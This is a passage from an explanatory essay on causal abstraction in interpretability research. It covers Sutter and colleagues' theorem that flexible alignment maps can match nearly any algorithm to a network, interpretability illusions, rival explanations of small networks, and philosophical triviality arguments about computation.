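The proof uses a map that rewrites the activations for each input as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the input on its own. Suppose the list is (17, 17) for (1, 1, 0, 1) and (23, 23) for (0, 0, 1, 1). Replacing the first 17 with 23 gives (23, 17), which no input produces without a swap, so the map can translate it back into any activations that don't already correspond to another list.

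The combination identifies both inputs, which is enough to look up the algorithm's output after the swap. For "both equalities" the output is "no", so the map translates (23, 17) into activations that make the network output "no". For "first argument" the output is "yes", so a different map translates the same combination into activations that lead to "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough unused ones to keep the map reversible. The same network matches both algorithms perfectly because each map contains the outputs of its own algorithm.

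The hand-built network is an exception. Its hidden layer responds identically to (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so no map can recover x₁ from it, and "first argument" remains ruled out. Networks that discard this much information may be uncommon. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if we ignore rounding by the computer. They also ran a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no two that produced the same activations.

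### Matching an algorithm to random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly flexible maps, from single neurons to rotations to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They began with the equality task, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, accuracy after swaps was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as Geiger's earlier team had found. With the flexible maps, both equality algorithms matched almost perfectly at every layer, so the comparisons had seemed to be available mainly in the early layers only because the maps were linear. The most flexible map also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

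The other main task was to complete a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second friend named. The algorithm then picks the other friend.

Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with all four. When the models had random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size. It was less accurate for the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models than for their random versions, perhaps because the trained models' activations were concentrated in a few directions and so were harder to map.

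These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They also show that the ability comes from the trained map. Without a swap, translating the activations and then back leaves the model unchanged, so a random model still can't choose the right name. It can do so only after a swap, when the map determines what the later layers receive.

### The algorithm that did not fit

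According to the theorem, "First argument" should also have matched, but its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limited capacity of their maps. The map in the proof has to memorise an enormous table of answers. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps got more than 99% of them right, but one trained on the full set of 1.28 million did not exceed 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on.

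The network's activations made "first argument" especially hard to fit. Among the inputs, the closest pair that differed in one of the two equalities was about twice as far apart as the closest pair that agreed on both. By the third layer, the ratio was about 45. Training had pushed together inputs that differ only in details the task doesn't need, such as the exact value of x₁. The information was still there, but a map had to magnify tiny differences to use it. A map of limited flexibility can therefore distinguish some algorithms, even though an unlimited one can't.

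### New names and simpler maps

The proof relies on what Sutter and colleagues call extreme overfitting, since building its map requires complete knowledge of the network and of every swap. The proof does not guarantee that the map will work on inputs that were not used to build it. In the main experiments, the maps worked on new sentences, but those sentences contained names from the training set. When the researchers tested the maps on entirely different names, the result for the 410-million-parameter model changed.

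| Map and test | Random weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, familiar names | perfect | perfect |
| Flexible, new names | no match | perfect |
| Linear, familiar names | well short of perfect | nearly perfect |
| Linear, new names | no match | reasonably high |

The map for the trained model also worked for names that were not in its training data. The map for the random model had apparently learned what to do with particular names, much as autoencoders trained on random networks get high scores by recognising particular words. This difference is the best evidence that matches with trained and random models differ in kind.

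The maps needed for a good match also became simpler as the model learned. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps reveal what the model really does, but say they can't justify it formally. In some cases a linear map scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

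They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume in advance that the network encodes its variables linearly and will miss any it encodes differently, but if they allow every map, they can match almost anything. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow to get a better match, and the older debate about the strength of probes didn't produce one either.

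The more often networks use non-linear codes, the more serious the dilemma is in practice. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found such a code in small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. But Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, though researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample.

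### Several explanations for a six-neuron network

Even when the maps are restricted, more than one explanation may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR perfectly. The team looked for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use.

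One approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interpret its neurons. Many circuits reproduced XOR without error. Within a single circuit, several assignments of logic gates to neurons also agreed with all of the neurons' activations.

The other approach, used in causal abstraction, starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match it. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both matched with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Each also matched in several places in the network. These matches used groups of ordinary neurons, so they can't be the result of flexible maps like those of Sutter and colleagues.

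Some of these differences may only be in labeling. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if "active" means 1, and NAND (not both) if "active" means 0. XOR can then be described as "OR but not AND" or as "OR and NAND", which are the same procedure. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, these would still be incompatible explanations. A disagreement about which neurons compute a step is more serious, because it concerns how the network gets from input to output.

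Méloux and colleagues fixed in advance both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so one also cannot dismiss the conflicts as descriptions at different levels of detail, as one might with the clock and pizza algorithms. They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with several explanations, but one who wants to know how it reaches its answers needs stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

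### Directions that matter only during an intervention

An intervention along a single direction can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an "interpretability illusion" arises from two directions in a network's activations. One, called disconnected, tracks a feature but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, hardly varies on normal inputs but would affect the output if it did.

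Suppose the disconnected direction has the value 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and the dormant direction is always 0. The network uses the feature in some other way. A researcher takes an input without the feature, whose activations are (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal between the two directions with that of an input with the feature, whose activations are (1, 0). This adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The change activates the dormant direction, so the output changes as if the feature were present.

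Copying either direction alone would have had no effect, because the disconnected one doesn't influence the output and the dormant one is 0 in both runs. The diagonal appears to carry the feature only because the intervention combines the two. The problem extends to larger subspaces, since adding directions that stay nearly constant doesn't change the result. Makelov and colleagues think suitable directions probably exist in any high-dimensional activation space.

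Geiger, an author of the original paper, also co-wrote a 2024 reply with Wu and colleagues. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues argue that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention and are not a basic flaw in the method. They also argue that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The diagonal counts as a cause if a cause is anything that reliably changes the output when manipulated, but not if a cause must be part of the route by which the network normally produces the output. How a network reasons is a question about the normal route, so the warning still applies even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition.

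### Rocks, counterfactuals and computation

Philosophers argued about a similar problem long before anyone trained an alignment map. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) gave what philosophers now call triviality arguments against a simple account of what it takes for a physical object to run a computation. On this account, an object runs a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states so that the two sequences match.

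This is too easy to satisfy. A parity machine goes through the states even, odd, odd, even and odd as it reads 1011. A rock warming in the sun also passes through five slightly different physical states over five seconds. If we pair the first with "even", the second and third with "odd", the fourth with "even" and the fifth with "odd", the rock has computed the parity of 1011. We can do the same for any other computation with a definite sequence of states. If almost any object implements almost any computation, we learn very little about a brain from the claim that it computes something. Kolen makes a similar complaint, that an observer can change a system's complexity by redrawing its regions.

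David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not occur. If the string had been 1001, the parity machine would have ended in "even". The rock's states would not have changed to match, because the string has no effect on the rock. He also required the object to have separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the computation's state, with matching causal relations among them.

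Geiger and colleagues read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument, although Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the older debate. Unlike the rock, the matched network has the correct counterfactual behaviour. It gives the algorithm's answer for every input and after every swap of internal values taken from real inputs, including swaps that create combinations no input would produce. Correct counterfactual behaviour is therefore not enough to rule out unwanted algorithms.

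The requirement for separate parts is more effective if the parts must be neurons, or other components that one can identify without the map, because the theorem then doesn't apply. Without that condition, the translated code can meet the requirement, since each variable has its own part there and changing one leaves the others unchanged. Geiger and colleagues think the theorem plausibly affects every earlier causal account of implementation, but this is true only if those accounts don't limit translation.

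The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's and Searle's conclusion in one respect, because it covers only networks that already solve the task and preserve their inputs, and only algorithms for that task. It doesn't support the claim that ordinary objects, such as rocks, compute parity.

### Matches that explain

Geiger and colleagues accept the surprising conclusion that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They think such a match still lets a person control the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle, but they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. For example, the circuit with the unused comparison technically implements "both equalities", but that poorly explains why it succeeds.

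Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should also predict behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by working out two relations and comparing them, she should also manage a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, "both equalities" was wrong as a general account of her ability. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a change of currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

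This criterion can favour an algorithm that fits slightly worse. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats two different shapes as equal. "Both equalities" will fail on that case, while an amended algorithm that includes this exception will fit perfectly. But only the simpler algorithm lets a researcher describe the case as an error, in which the network misrepresents the two shapes. It is also more likely to be useful for untested shapes.

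*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without choosing an algorithm or interpreting either model. It demonstrates the method on toy and pretrained language models. The method could help researchers decide whether a finding about one model applies to another, but they would still have to work out what the shared algorithm is.

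Of the tests Sutter and colleagues ran, the one with new names comes closest to the standard that Geiger and colleagues propose. The trained model passed it and the random one failed, so the test separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not. But Sutter and colleagues ran it with only one algorithm, so it does not show whether a rival algorithm would also have passed on the trained model.
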